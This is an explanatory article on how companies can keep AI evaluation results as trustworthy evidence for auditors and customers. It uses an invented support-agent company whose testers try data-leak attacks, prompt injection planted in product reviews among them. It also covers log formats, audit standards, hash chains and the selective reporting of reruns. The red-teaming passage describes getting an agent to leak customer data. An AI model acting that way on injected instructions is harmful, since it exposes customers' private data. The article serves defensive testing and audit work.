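# Keeping AI evaluation results as evidence for audits and customer security reviews, and reporting the trends to management

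## What an AI evaluation produces and who asks to see it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of how an AI system behaves. Some evaluations measure ability, such as how many mathematics problems a system solves. Safety and security evaluations look for unwanted behaviour, such as a chatbot giving out private data or obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. Companies that build or sell AI systems run these tests to learn what to fix before a release. Auditors, regulators and customers increasingly ask to see the results too. They often ask months later and cannot repeat the test, so they have to rely on what the company kept. What the company should keep depends on what the test produces and who will read it.

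### Inside an evaluation run

Pellwick is an invented company, and its figures are invented too. It sells online shops a customer-support agent. An agent here is a program that uses a large language model (software that has learned from a large amount of text to write replies) and can also act through tools. Pellwick's agent looks up orders, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds. Pellwick rents access to the model from a large AI developer and adds its own written instructions, tools and filters.

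A shopper might talk the agent into revealing another customer's data, so Pellwick's testers write 400 attempts to make that happen. Each attempt is a *test case*, which consists of an input and a rule for what the agent must not do in response. In some cases the tester asks for the last order of a customer whose e-mail address he has. In others he poses as a courier with a torn label, or plants an instruction in a product review that the agent will read while it answers (a technique called prompt injection). The testers work on a copy of a shop's database that they have filled with made-up customers, so no real person's address is at risk. Each made-up address occurs only once, which makes a leak easy to spot.

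All 400 attempts use one fixed version of the agent, release 4.2. A version includes the model, the instructions, the tools and their permissions, and the filters. If the model's developer updates the model, Pellwick has a different version even though its own staff changed nothing, and the old results may no longer hold. An *evaluation run* is one execution of a set of test cases against one fixed version.

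For each test case, the test software writes a *transcript*, the full log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and any recorded reasoning (some models produce working notes before they reply). The tool calls are easy to overlook. An agent can fetch another customer's record and then decline the request in the chat, and someone who reads only the chat won't see that it fetched the record.

A *scorer* then decides whether each case passed. The scorer may be a rule, a program, another model or a person. Pellwick uses a program that searches everything the agent sent to the shopper for the planted addresses and phone numbers. The program is cheap to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it will miss a reply such as "it went to the house by the harbour". A language model would probably catch that reply, but it would make other mistakes, and its verdicts can shift when its developer updates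 it. People are slow and sometimes disagree. Because the choice of scorer affects the result, a reader needs to know what the scorer was to understand what a pass means.

Twelve of the 400 attempts succeed, so the summary score is 12/400. This is a failure rate of 3%, which a sales team will prefer to report as a pass rate of 97%. The 3% applies to attempts that the testers chose to be hard to resist. It is not the chance that a conversation leaks data, because ordinary shoppers mostly ask where their parcel is. The rate also depends heavily on the mix of attempts. If the testers had added another 400 weak attempts and none had succeeded, the rate would have dropped to 1.5% without any change in the agent.

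The measured failure rate also depends partly on chance. If the 400 attempts were independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) for the pool's failure rate would be about 1.7% to 5.2%. Attempts that share a trick tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Pellwick could conclude very little from a drop from 3% to 2.5% at the next release.

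### Failures and findings

A *failure* is one test case in which the system did what the test forbids. Pellwick's invented run has twelve failures. A *finding* is a confirmed problem, based on one or more failures, with an owner and a status. A person has to read the transcripts and work out why each leak happened to turn failures into findings.

At Pellwick, the reader finds that nine of the twelve leaks have the same cause. The order-lookup tool returns any order whose number the agent supplies, without checking that the shopper in the chat placed it. In the other three, the tool worked as intended. A gift recipient may ask where the parcel is, and the agent needs the buyer's order to answer, but it also gave out the buyer's home address. Pellwick therefore has two findings from twelve failures. The engineers who maintain the tool own the missing check, and the staff who write the agent's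 instructions own the gift problem.

The number of failures and the number of findings can change independently. If the testers add fifty more ways of exploiting the missing check, failures will rise sharply while the number of findings stays at two. A single failure can also be a finding by itself, and a serious one. Some failures are false alarms. For example, a scorer may flag a case in which the agent only read the tester's own address back to him, and that case is no longer counted as a failure once a person has reviewed the transcript. Someone who asks Pellwick how many problems it found should be told two, and should be able to ask for the twelve transcripts behind that answer.

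### Four readers

An internal auditor works for the company but is independent of the team she audits. She checks whether the company follows its own rules. Suppose Pellwick's policy is that a named person reads every failed transcript within five working days. The auditor picks a few of the twelve and looks for the reader's name and the date. She does not judge whether 3% is a good score. If nobody wrote down who read the transcripts, she reports that, even though the engineers fixed both findings the same afternoon.

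An outside auditor or a regulator checks the company against a law or a published standard. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a catalogue of security controls for AI and guidance on how to audit each one. Under its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor first obtains a complete list of the models that the provider developed or modified in the period, and cross-checks it against training logs and deployment systems. The auditor then draws a sample from the list and confirms that each model in it went through adversarial testing (testing by people or programs that play the attacker) before release. An auditor who instead sampled only from records the company selected could miss a model that was released untested. The auditor also checks whether the provider documented the test findings, changed its controls as a result, and tested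 again after the fixes.

Those guidelines are for companies that train models, and Pellwick only builds on one. Much of the procedure would still apply, since a list of agent releases can replace the list of models.

The customer's security reviewer has a narrower question, which is whether the product is safe enough to buy. She works for a shop considering Pellwick's agent, and she typically starts with a security questionnaire, a list of questions the supplier must answer before the sale. The invented 3% is of limited use to her. She wants to know whether Pellwick has fixed the missing check and the gift problem in the release her shop would get, and how Pellwick knows.

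Management has to decide what to fix and what to stop. Pellwick's directors need to know that there are two findings, how serious each could be, who is handling them, and whether release 4.2 should go out in the meantime. The Cloud Security Alliance also has auditors confirm that a provider uses its security metrics when deciding whether to promote a model or roll it back, so a dashboard that informs no decisions would not pass.

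### Why the demand has grown

AI companies have long tested their own products and chosen which results to publish. Laws in California, New York and the European Union then required developers of powerful models to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that these laws generally rely on documents that developers write about themselves. The newest rules and promises add checks by an outsider.

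Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The act covers "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, such a developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million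 for each later one.

In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signing, independence means that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the outcome. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require her to read them on its premises and take no copies.

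The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the act requires it to publish and follow. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm companies' compliance "with their own standards". The act lists topics that the framework has to cover, which limits how empty it can be, but a developer with modest promises should still find the audit easier than one with strict promises. A clean report would show that the developer kept its promises, but not that the auditor had independently judged the model safe.

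On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The trade outlet CIO Dive reported that a companion law, SB 813, establishes how third-party verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator who also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives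 both sets of reports. The signatories have no common auditor or testing method, so two of them could both report a successful audit after quite different examinations.

The companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of December 4, 2026, in The Jerusalem Post. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants more than that and called in a November 30 essay for third-party audits that could block the deployment of an unsafe system, according to Gupta's summary in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits'*.

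The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. Providers can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. The overview gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement of the duties. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Signatories to that chapter evaluate their models, by adversarial testing among other methods, and decide whether the risks are acceptable before they proceed.

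None of this binds Pellwick directly, because it has trained no frontier model, its invented revenue is far below $500 million, and it was not invited to the White House. Two law firms nevertheless expect the effects to reach companies of its size. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the Illinois act will change supplier contracts and the checks that buyers make before a purchase. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. Both firms sell compliance advice, and it is too early to measure either effect. Still, the forecasts are plausible, because a buyer who has read that the largest developers submit to outside audits will wonder why her support-chat supplier has no similar evidence.

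Pellwick can get some of the information the buyer wants from its model's provider. Under the Code's transparency chapter, as artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises it, a signatory gives the companies that build on its model the necessary documentation within 14 days of a request, unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. That documentation helps with questions about the model but doesn't cover Pellwick's own order-lookup tool, which caused nine of the twelve leaks. The buyer has only Pellwick's tests as evidence about that tool.

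## What an evaluation record must contain

An *evaluation record* is everything a company stores about a test run: the results, settings, versions, transcripts and the decisions that people based on them. Pellwick's run of 400 attempts produced a score, 12/400, and a log file in which the test software automatically saved the settings and transcripts. The company may later publish a report containing whatever its staff choose to tell outsiders. The evaluation record is broader than the score, the log file or the report.

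The log file records only what happens while the software is running, so it is not the whole evaluation record, even if it runs to gigabytes and looks complete. People at Pellwick decided beforehand how many leaks would be too many, and afterwards whether release 4.2 could ship. An auditor will ask about both decisions, and the log will include them only if someone adds them.

### Five blocks from a research schema

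Similarly, researchers often cannot compare each other's results. LLaMA 65B, an older language model from Meta, has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap of almost 15 points to different test software, HELM for one score and lm-eval-harness for the other. Someone who saw only the two scores might have concluded that Meta had changed the model.

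To show such differences, they propose a schema (a fixed list of fields, with rules for what each can contain) and collect published results in that format. The schema has five blocks.

The *source* block records who produced the result and how. It shows whether the model's developer or an outsider ran the test, and whether someone measured the number or copied it from a paper. Pellwick's entry would show that the company tested its own product, which a buyer should know before reading the score.

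The *model* block records which model the testers used and whether they ran it through a company's online service or on their own machines. The same model can give different answers when different companies host it.

The *generation settings* block records how the model produced its replies, including the temperature (how random the choice of words is) and the maximum reply length. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, its field stays blank instead of showing a default value that may be wrong.

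The *results* block states the score, its uncertainty, and whether a lower score is better. A score of 0.31 would be good on a test for toxic language but poor on a programming test. Pellwick's record also needs to state whether lower is better for its 3%, since a hurried reader could mistake that figure for a pass rate.

The last block, *instance-level data*, has one entry per test case, with the input, the output, the score and, for an agent, the tool calls. This block is optional for contributors, but Pellwick needed it because the overall result of 12/400 doesn't show that nine of the leaks had the same cause.

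In practice, people leave many of these fields empty. Batzner and colleagues found that, on average across the 31 reporting formats in the collection, only 27% of entries name the service that ran the model and 23% give the temperature. Much of the collection comes from academic papers and public leaderboards, so these figures describe what people publish. Companies may keep more detailed records privately.

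### What other formats add

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), from a second research project, checks such collections for missing information. It found that 96.5% of the results examined lacked at least one of the few settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of those settings and the developers none. A supplier that reports on its own product, as Pellwick does, should expect a reader who knows about these findings to ask for the settings.

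The project also reviewed 52 papers and listed what a good evaluation report should cover, starting with the purpose of the test and the scoring rules, which are set well before the run. However, the cards include only items that are likely to appear in published material. Commitments made before a run are left to other systems, such as preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before they collect data. That limit is sensible for a tool that gathers public results, but an auditor cares a great deal about what the company committed to beforehand.

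The format closest to an audit record comes from the European Union's regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company and a public authority test an AI system together before the company sells it. Every member state must have at least one by August 2027. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes a database for the results. It stores automated tests and manual checks in one structure, along with the data, test configuration and legal requirements they relate to. A supplier who influences which tests are selected can make its product look good by leaving some out, so the database also keeps the list of selected tests, which lets the authority see what was not tested.

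The team tried parts of the system on an Italian startup's assistant, which helps companies write data-protection assessments. In the first run, a fair share of prompt-injection attacks worked. The startup added safeguards, and a second run went better. The database held the results of both runs and the legal experts' reading of the remaining risk, all of which went into an appendix to the official report. A single database can therefore hold test results alongside people's judgements about them. However, the trial covered only one small product, and the team ran the tests elsewhere and imported the results. The trial also produced no audit logs, so it did not test the part of the design meant to reveal later changes.

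Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's test software, records more about the run itself. According to *inspect_ai.log*, the institute's reference to the log format, each log contains a status (started, success, cancelled or error), the versions of the software packages, and the exact version of the test code. It also flags code changes that nobody had committed to the version history, so an auditor who later fetches the named version can tell that it differs from the code that ran. The log also lists any settings that someone changed during the run, and any cases in which a different model replaced the one under test.

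### What an audit needs beyond these formats

An auditor wants to know what score counted as a pass and when the company decided that. Suppose Pellwick's limit was four failures in 400, or 1%. Release 4.2 had twelve failures, or 3%, so it would miss that limit but pass with a limit of 5%. If the record doesn't date the limit, the auditor cannot tell whether someone chose 5% after seeing the result. The research schema has no dedicated field for a pass criterion. It requires the time at which someone created the record, but the time of the test is optional. An audit needs both times and the date the company set the criterion.

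The record also needs the names of the people who ran the tests, read the failed transcripts and approved the result. The source block identifies an organisation, which is enough for a researcher comparing leaderboards. Pellwick's internal auditor needs the names because she may want to question those people, and because the same person should probably not do all three jobs. Inspect can record some of this information. When a user tags a finished log as reviewed, the log keeps the reviewer's name and any reason given.

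Crashed and excluded cases can change a score in ways the score itself doesn't show. If 20 of Pellwick's 400 cases had crashed and the other 380 had produced the twelve leaks, leaving out the crashes would give 12/380, or 3.2%, and counting them as harmless would give 12/400, or 3%. If all 20 would have been leaks, the true figure would be 32/400, or 8%. That is plausible, because an attack that confuses the agent enough to leak data might also make it crash. Inspect keeps separate counts of planned, completed and unscored cases, so a reader can at least see that some are missing.

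The same software makes it easy to change the denominator after a run. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log* page lists one command that excludes cases from a finished run's metrics and another that scores them as empty attempts, which would presumably count as passes in a leak test. Both commands have honest uses. An exclusion carries the name of the person who made it, but the function that reverses an exclusion does not require a name or a reason. The run's status can also be misleading. Someone recovering a crashed run can close the unfinished cases as terminated, and the log can then end up with the status "success". Pellwick should therefore keep its own short list of every attempt at the run and every case it left out, with reasons.

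The record also needs an entry for retries. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log even when a run is interrupted, and a retry creates a new log without overwriting the old one. The retry reuses finished cases to save money. If the supplier updated the model between the interruption and the retry, the new log mixes answers from two versions and no longer describes a run as defined here. A company that keeps only the last log could also, in principle, stop and restart a run until it liked the result.

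The log contains the scorer's name and settings, but usually not how often it is wrong. The scorer can flag a harmless reply or miss a real leak. Pellwick already finds the wrongly flagged replies, because a person reads every failed transcript. Missed leaks are recorded as passes, so someone also has to read a random sample of the passed transcripts. The record should include the sample size, what the reader found, and which version of the scorer they checked.

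The record must also identify the exact system tested, including the scaffold, which is the software that connects the model to its instructions and tools. According to figures that Batzner and colleagues collected, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 77.8% of tasks on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark in one scaffold and 42.2% in another. With the earlier Opus 4.1, the second scaffold did better, at 51.1% to 42.2%. These scores measure ability and should not be read as leak rates. But since the scaffold can change a score by 35 points, a buyer learns little about a finished product from knowing only that Opus 4.5 was tested. Pellwick's record therefore has to list each tool, what that tool may read or change, and the version of the filters.

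Finally, the record needs to link failures to the findings and the release decision that followed. If these sit in three systems with no common reference number, the auditor has to reconstruct the connection from dates and people's memories. An engineer who opens a finding next year should also be able to trace it back to the original transcripts, or she may fix the wrong problem.

### A complete record

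The table shows what Pellwick's record could look like. All names, numbers and dates in it are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | EV-142, October 13, 2026, 09:10 to 13:45 UTC |
| Question | Can a shopper make the agent reveal another customer's data? |
| Test cases | Data-disclosure set, version 7, 400 cases, with a checksum for each |
| Pass criterion | At most 4 failures in 400. H. Brandt (head of security) set this limit on September 28, 2026 |
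| People | R. Tolley ran the tests. M. Sorley read the failed transcripts on October 14. H. Brandt approved the record on October 16 |
| System tested | Agent release 4.2: rented model (supplier's version of August 20, 2026); instructions, version 31; filters, version 2.1; tools: order lookup (can read every order), address change, refunds up to $50 |
| Test environment | Copy of a shop's database with made-up customers, version 12 |
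| Generation settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 800 tokens (word pieces) per reply, one try per case |
| Test software | Version number, package list and code version; no uncommitted changes |
| Attempts | The first attempt stopped after 260 cases, 8 of them leaks, when the model service failed. The second started again from the beginning and completed all 400. Nobody excluded a case |
| Scorer | Search for planted addresses and phone numbers, version 1.3. It flagged 13 cases. M. Sorley overturned one, in which the agent had repeated the tester's own address. She also read 100 random cases out of the 387 without a flag and found no leak |
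| Result | 12 failures in 400 (3.0%; 95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%). Lower is better |
| Transcripts | 660 files, covering both attempts, with their location |
| Findings | F-31: order lookup does not check who placed the order (9 failures; owner: tools team). F-32: agent gives gift recipients the buyer's address (3 failures; owner: instructions team) |
| Not tested | Languages other than English; chats of more than 20 messages |
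| Release decision | On October 19, L. Amsel (product director) blocked release 4.2 because the run exceeded the limit. Reference D-57 |

Most of the record takes little work, because the test software can fill in the settings, versions and times. People have to write perhaps six of the entries themselves, and those tend to go missing when a release is late. Each finding would also have a severity rank, based on how much harm it could do. Nothing in the table prevents someone from editing the record later, so the company has to protect it separately.

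An auditor will wonder whether Pellwick threw away the 260 results from its first attempt and started again because it disliked them. The entry about that attempt shows eight leaks in 260, or 3.1%. This is almost the same rate as in the full run, so the restart did not improve the score.

The check recorded in the scorer entry does not rule out missed leaks. M. Sorley read 100 of the 387 unflagged cases and found none, but if ten of the 387 were leaks, a random sample of 100 would still miss all ten almost 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, the sample therefore rules out ten or more missed leaks, but not nine. Nine more would bring the run to 21 failures, or 5.3%, which is above the top of the interval in the results row. That interval accounts for chance in the choice of test cases, but not for the scorer's mistakes. Pellwick could reduce this uncertainty by reading all 387 cases,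 which might take one person a few days.

### Hard cases

The record should show which version of the model Pellwick tested, but Pellwick may not know this for a rented model. Some suppliers put a date in the model's name, as in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-11-20, while others use undated names such as Google's gemini-2.5-pro. Both examples come from Batzner and colleagues' guide for contributors. A supplier could change the model behind an undated name, and Pellwick's records from before and after would show the same name. When the name is undated, the company should write down the name, the exact hours of the run and what the supplier has promised about updates, and state that the version is uncertain. It can also repeat a small fixed set of cases every week. A sudden shift in the answers would suggest that something had changed, although a small set will miss subtle changes.

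For several large suppliers, Inspect keeps the identification number of each request, except when it sends requests in batches. In a later dispute, Pellwick can use that number to ask the supplier what happened to a particular request. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect by default stores the full raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. A company that wants the rest for an audit must turn on that storage before the run.

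If a language model does the scoring, the record must also contain that model's name and version, its instructions and settings, and its error rate against human readers. Suppose Pellwick replaces its search program with a language model before release 4.3, and the new scorer catches replies that the old program missed, such as "it went to the house by the harbour". Failures may go up even though the agent has not changed. To compare the two releases fairly, Pellwick can run the new scorer on the stored transcripts of release 4.2. It should keep the old scores in the record next to the new ones, because it used them to decide on the release. When someone corrects an individual score, Inspect keeps the original and lets the editor add their name and reason.

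Pellwick's test cases last a few messages, but an agent that reconciles a month of refunds could work for hours and make thousands of tool calls. It might pay the wrong customer and reverse the payment an hour later, and a scorer that compares only the final account balances would pass it. The transcript therefore has to include every tool call with its time, and the record has to specify whether a mistake that the agent corrected counts as a failure. Many long runs also end because they reach a limit on time or messages. Inspect notes which limit stopped a case, which matters because an agent that ran out of time before it could do harm might have done harm if it had kept running. The research schema handles a single agent and its tool calls but, as its designers acknowledge, only partly handles several agents working together.

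When an outside tester runs an evaluation, the tester holds most of the record. Pellwick may receive a 20-page document with a score and a few examples. It should file that document as a result it received, separate from results it measured itself. It should also ask for the version tested, the test cases and the transcripts, ideally before signing the contract. If the tester refuses to hand over the test cases, perhaps because she wants to reuse them with other clients, the record should at least show that she has them and how long she will keep them.

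Pellwick should also avoid putting the outsider's figure on the same chart as its own. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A single party reported 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so the 51.9% comes from a small and probably unusual part of the data. Still, a difference between Pellwick's 3% and an outsider's 6% could easily come from the method. When results conflict, Batzner and colleagues propose keeping both and marking the disagreement without declaring a winner, which would suit a company too. If a record contains an error, they add a corrected one and leave the old one in place with a pointer to the new one.

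### How far a record makes a run reproducible

A result is reproducible if another person can get a consistent result using the same test cases, code, settings and conditions. Batzner and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as requiring risk assessments to be reproducible. They also tested reproducibility themselves by rerunning fourteen benchmarks on three models and comparing their scores, case by case, with those HELM's developers had released.

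One benchmark's results could not be compared for any of the three models. Both sets of results covered 1,000 test cases with the same numbering, but none of the cases matched. A newer version of a data-handling package had changed the order of the rows, so the same selection procedure picked different examples. Comparing by case number would have paired unrelated questions without any warning. Checksums of the cases' contents revealed the problem, so the sample record includes them.

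On another benchmark, one model's replies in the official run were all blank and scored zero. The model had answered, but every answer began with a line break, and the settings told the software to stop reading at the first line break. The official run used an outside hosting service. When the researchers ran the model themselves with a software library, the replies were not blank. The converted records showed that the official replies were blank but not why, so the researchers had to go back to the original program's files and source code to find the cause. A company that deletes the raw files and keeps only a summary would be unable to go back and check them.

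Chance accounts for some of the other differences. About 92% of the scores matched on one test of factual knowledge, where the settings deliberately allowed random variation. A formula from the same work helps to judge such a figure. If a case has probability *p* of failing each time, two runs give the same verdict with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If each of Pellwick's 400 cases had a 3% chance of a leak, two runs of the identical agent would agree on about 94% of them and disagree on about 23. Agreement is higher with real cases because some attacks nearly always work and others never do. If twelve attacks always succeeded and the other 388 always failed, the two runs would match completely.

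So an auditor who repeats Pellwick's run can check whether the new total is plausible given the old one, but she shouldn't demand the same twelve failures. Eight or sixteen would be plausible, but sixty would mean that something in the record is wrong or missing. Inspect can export a run's settings to a file and start a new run from it, which saves her from copying them by hand. The file doesn't restore Pellwick's tools or database, so Pellwick also has to keep the code of release 4.2 and the made-up customers.

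Once the supplier withdraws the rented model, which may happen within a year or two, nobody can repeat the run. The auditor can still recount the failures from the stored transcripts, rerun the scorer and check that both findings follow from what the agent did. These checks would catch a miscount or a faulty scorer, but they would not show whether the agent would leak the same data if someone tried again.

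## When a stored record counts as evidence

Anyone at Pellwick who can edit the record of run EV-142 could change twelve failures to four, and the record would look just as convincing. Before an auditor relies on it, she needs reasons to believe it is authentic, unaltered, complete and made at the time of the events it describes.

Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI testers have. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, requires auditors who use information produced by the company to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to keep it so. Under the standard, more evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality. *AS 1105* doesn't cover AI tests, but by the same reasoning, 660 transcripts of doubtful origin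 are hardly better evidence than ten.

### Testing the four conditions

A record is *authentic* if it comes from the run it describes. If Pellwick's test software kept the model supplier's request numbers, the auditor can pick a few and ask the supplier whether it received those requests on October 13. PCAOB regards evidence from a knowledgeable outsider as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, but AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, warns auditors not to assume that outside information is always better. The supplier, for example, can confirm that the requests arrived, but it may not know whether release 4.2 or 4.1 sent them.

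A record is *unaltered* if nobody has changed it since it was made. To test this, the auditor compares it with a copy, or a fingerprint of the file, that was kept where people who might want to change it had no access. The same test applies to documents that Pellwick received from others. If an outside tester sent a report, the auditor can ask the tester for her own copy. For audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, the PCAOB requires auditors to check whether the company modified such electronic documents, or to test its controls over them.

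A record is *complete* if nothing relevant is missing. Some gaps are visible in the record itself. For example, EV-142 had one attempt of 260 cases and another of 400, so there should be 660 transcripts. A missing run is harder to notice. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, points out that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, she might start from shipping documents. To find unrecorded runs at Pellwick, she could start from the model supplier's invoice. If October's invoice covers enough requests for five runs and Pellwick has records of three, she should ask about the other two.

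A record is *made at the time* if people wrote things down as they happened. M. Sorley read the failed transcripts on October 14. Notes she wrote that day are better evidence than notes she wrote in March, a week before the audit. The March notes could still be honest and useful, but they should carry their real date and be marked as reconstructed. The auditor can't just interview her instead, because the PCAOB does not accept staff's answers alone as enough to conclude that a control works.

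A record can meet all four conditions and still be wrong. If the scorer missed nine leaks, the record will contain a score that is too low, even if it is authentic and unaltered. The AICPA therefore lists accuracy among the factors that determine whether information is good evidence, along with completeness, authenticity and susceptibility to management bias.

### Hashes, chains and timestamps

Append-only storage accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones, sometimes only until a set date. It protects a record only once it arrives. If someone edits a file on a laptop on October 14 and uploads it on October 16, the storage will protect the edited version. An administrator who can turn off this protection can still change or delete records.

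A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who has the hash from October can therefore recalculate it in March to check whether the file has changed. Exporting the data again with the fields in a different order will change the hash even if every value is the same, so Pellwick should keep the original file.

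A person who can edit a file may also be able to replace its stored hash. A *hash chain* makes this harder by using each entry's hash to compute the next one. The hash for record *r*ᵢ is *h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), where H is the hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. Here is a chain of three records, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
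|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EV-141 | 0000 | a3f9 |
| 2 | EV-142, 12 failures | a3f9 | 5d02 |
| 3 | EV-143 | 5d02 | e871 |

If someone changes the 12 in entry 2 to a 4, the hash of entry 2 changes too, say to 91bc. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 5d02, so anyone who checks the chain will notice the mismatch. A more careful forger also writes 91bc into entry 3, which changes that entry's hash from e871 to 0f6d. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who kept e871 elsewhere can tell that it has changed. The same is true if someone cuts off the last entry, because the two remaining entries still form a valid chain.

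So Pellwick has to deposit the latest hash with somebody else. One way is a *signed timestamp*:

1. Pellwick sends e871 to a timestamping authority, an outside service that never sees the records themselves.
2. The authority adds the date and time and signs the result with a secret key.
3. Pellwick stores the signed timestamp with the chain.
4. The auditor later recalculates all three hashes, compares the last one with the timestamp, and checks the signature with the authority's public key.

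The forger would now need the authority's signature on 0f6d with an October date. The timestamp proves that the chain existed in this form by that date. It doesn't prove when anyone did the work, and a record invented that morning gets the same timestamp as a real one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a proposal for checking AI reviews of grant applications, calls for a timestamp that predates any dispute. That makes sense, because a dispute gives the company a reason to change the record.

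Pellwick can also timestamp its pass criterion. If it timestamps the limit of four failures on September 28, it can prove that the limit existed before the October 13 result. It could still cheat by timestamping three limits, 1%, 3% and 5%, and later showing only the one that suits it. If all limits have to go into the same chain, the auditor can find the other two.

Hash chains take little computing time and detect changes to a log as designed. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) changed, reordered, inserted and deleted entries in 2,000 random trials, and the check caught every case. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) also caught every edit, deletion and reordering in a log of an AI agent's actions, and their full system added about 48 millionths of a second per action. The detection results mainly show that the programs work correctly, since detection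 follows from the mathematics.

Hashes can't show that a record is true. If R. Tolley had entered 4 failures before anyone calculated a hash, the chain would preserve the 4. Hashes also can't show that every event reached the log, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. A company could even keep two chains and show one to the auditor and the other to a customer. The auditor and customer would notice only if they compared hashes.

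*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that if a company runs its own append-only log, the reader still has to trust the company. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If two parties can agree on a neutral service beforehand, a timestamping authority may be the cheaper and simpler choice. They recommend a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust. Pellwick probably doesn't need a blockchain, because it can agree on a timestamping authority with its auditor.

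### Why Pellwick must log every run

Suppose a buyer asks Pellwick for a run of 100 attempts without a leak, and the agent's true failure rate is 3%. The chance that all 100 attempts pass is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If Pellwick does ten such runs, the chance of at least one clean run is 1 − (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰)¹⁰, or about 39%. Pellwick could then send the buyer an authentic, unaltered record of the clean run, made at the time, without disclosing the other nine. On average, ten runs would contain 30 failures in 1,000 attempts.

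An engineer can make the same selection without intending to deceive anyone, by blaming each bad result on the test server and rerunning the test until it passes.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, for example because each uses new attempts from a large pool. If the testers repeat the same 100 attempts and three of them always work, no number of reruns will produce a clean result. A larger run also makes it harder to get a pass by selecting the best of several runs. With the limit of 4 failures in 400 attempts and a true failure rate of 3%, a single run has about a 0.7% chance of passing, and ten runs have about a 7% chance of including at least one pass.

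AI developers have benefited from this kind of selection in public rankings. Chatbot Arena ranks models by letting people vote on their answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how it let a few large companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release, according to Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*

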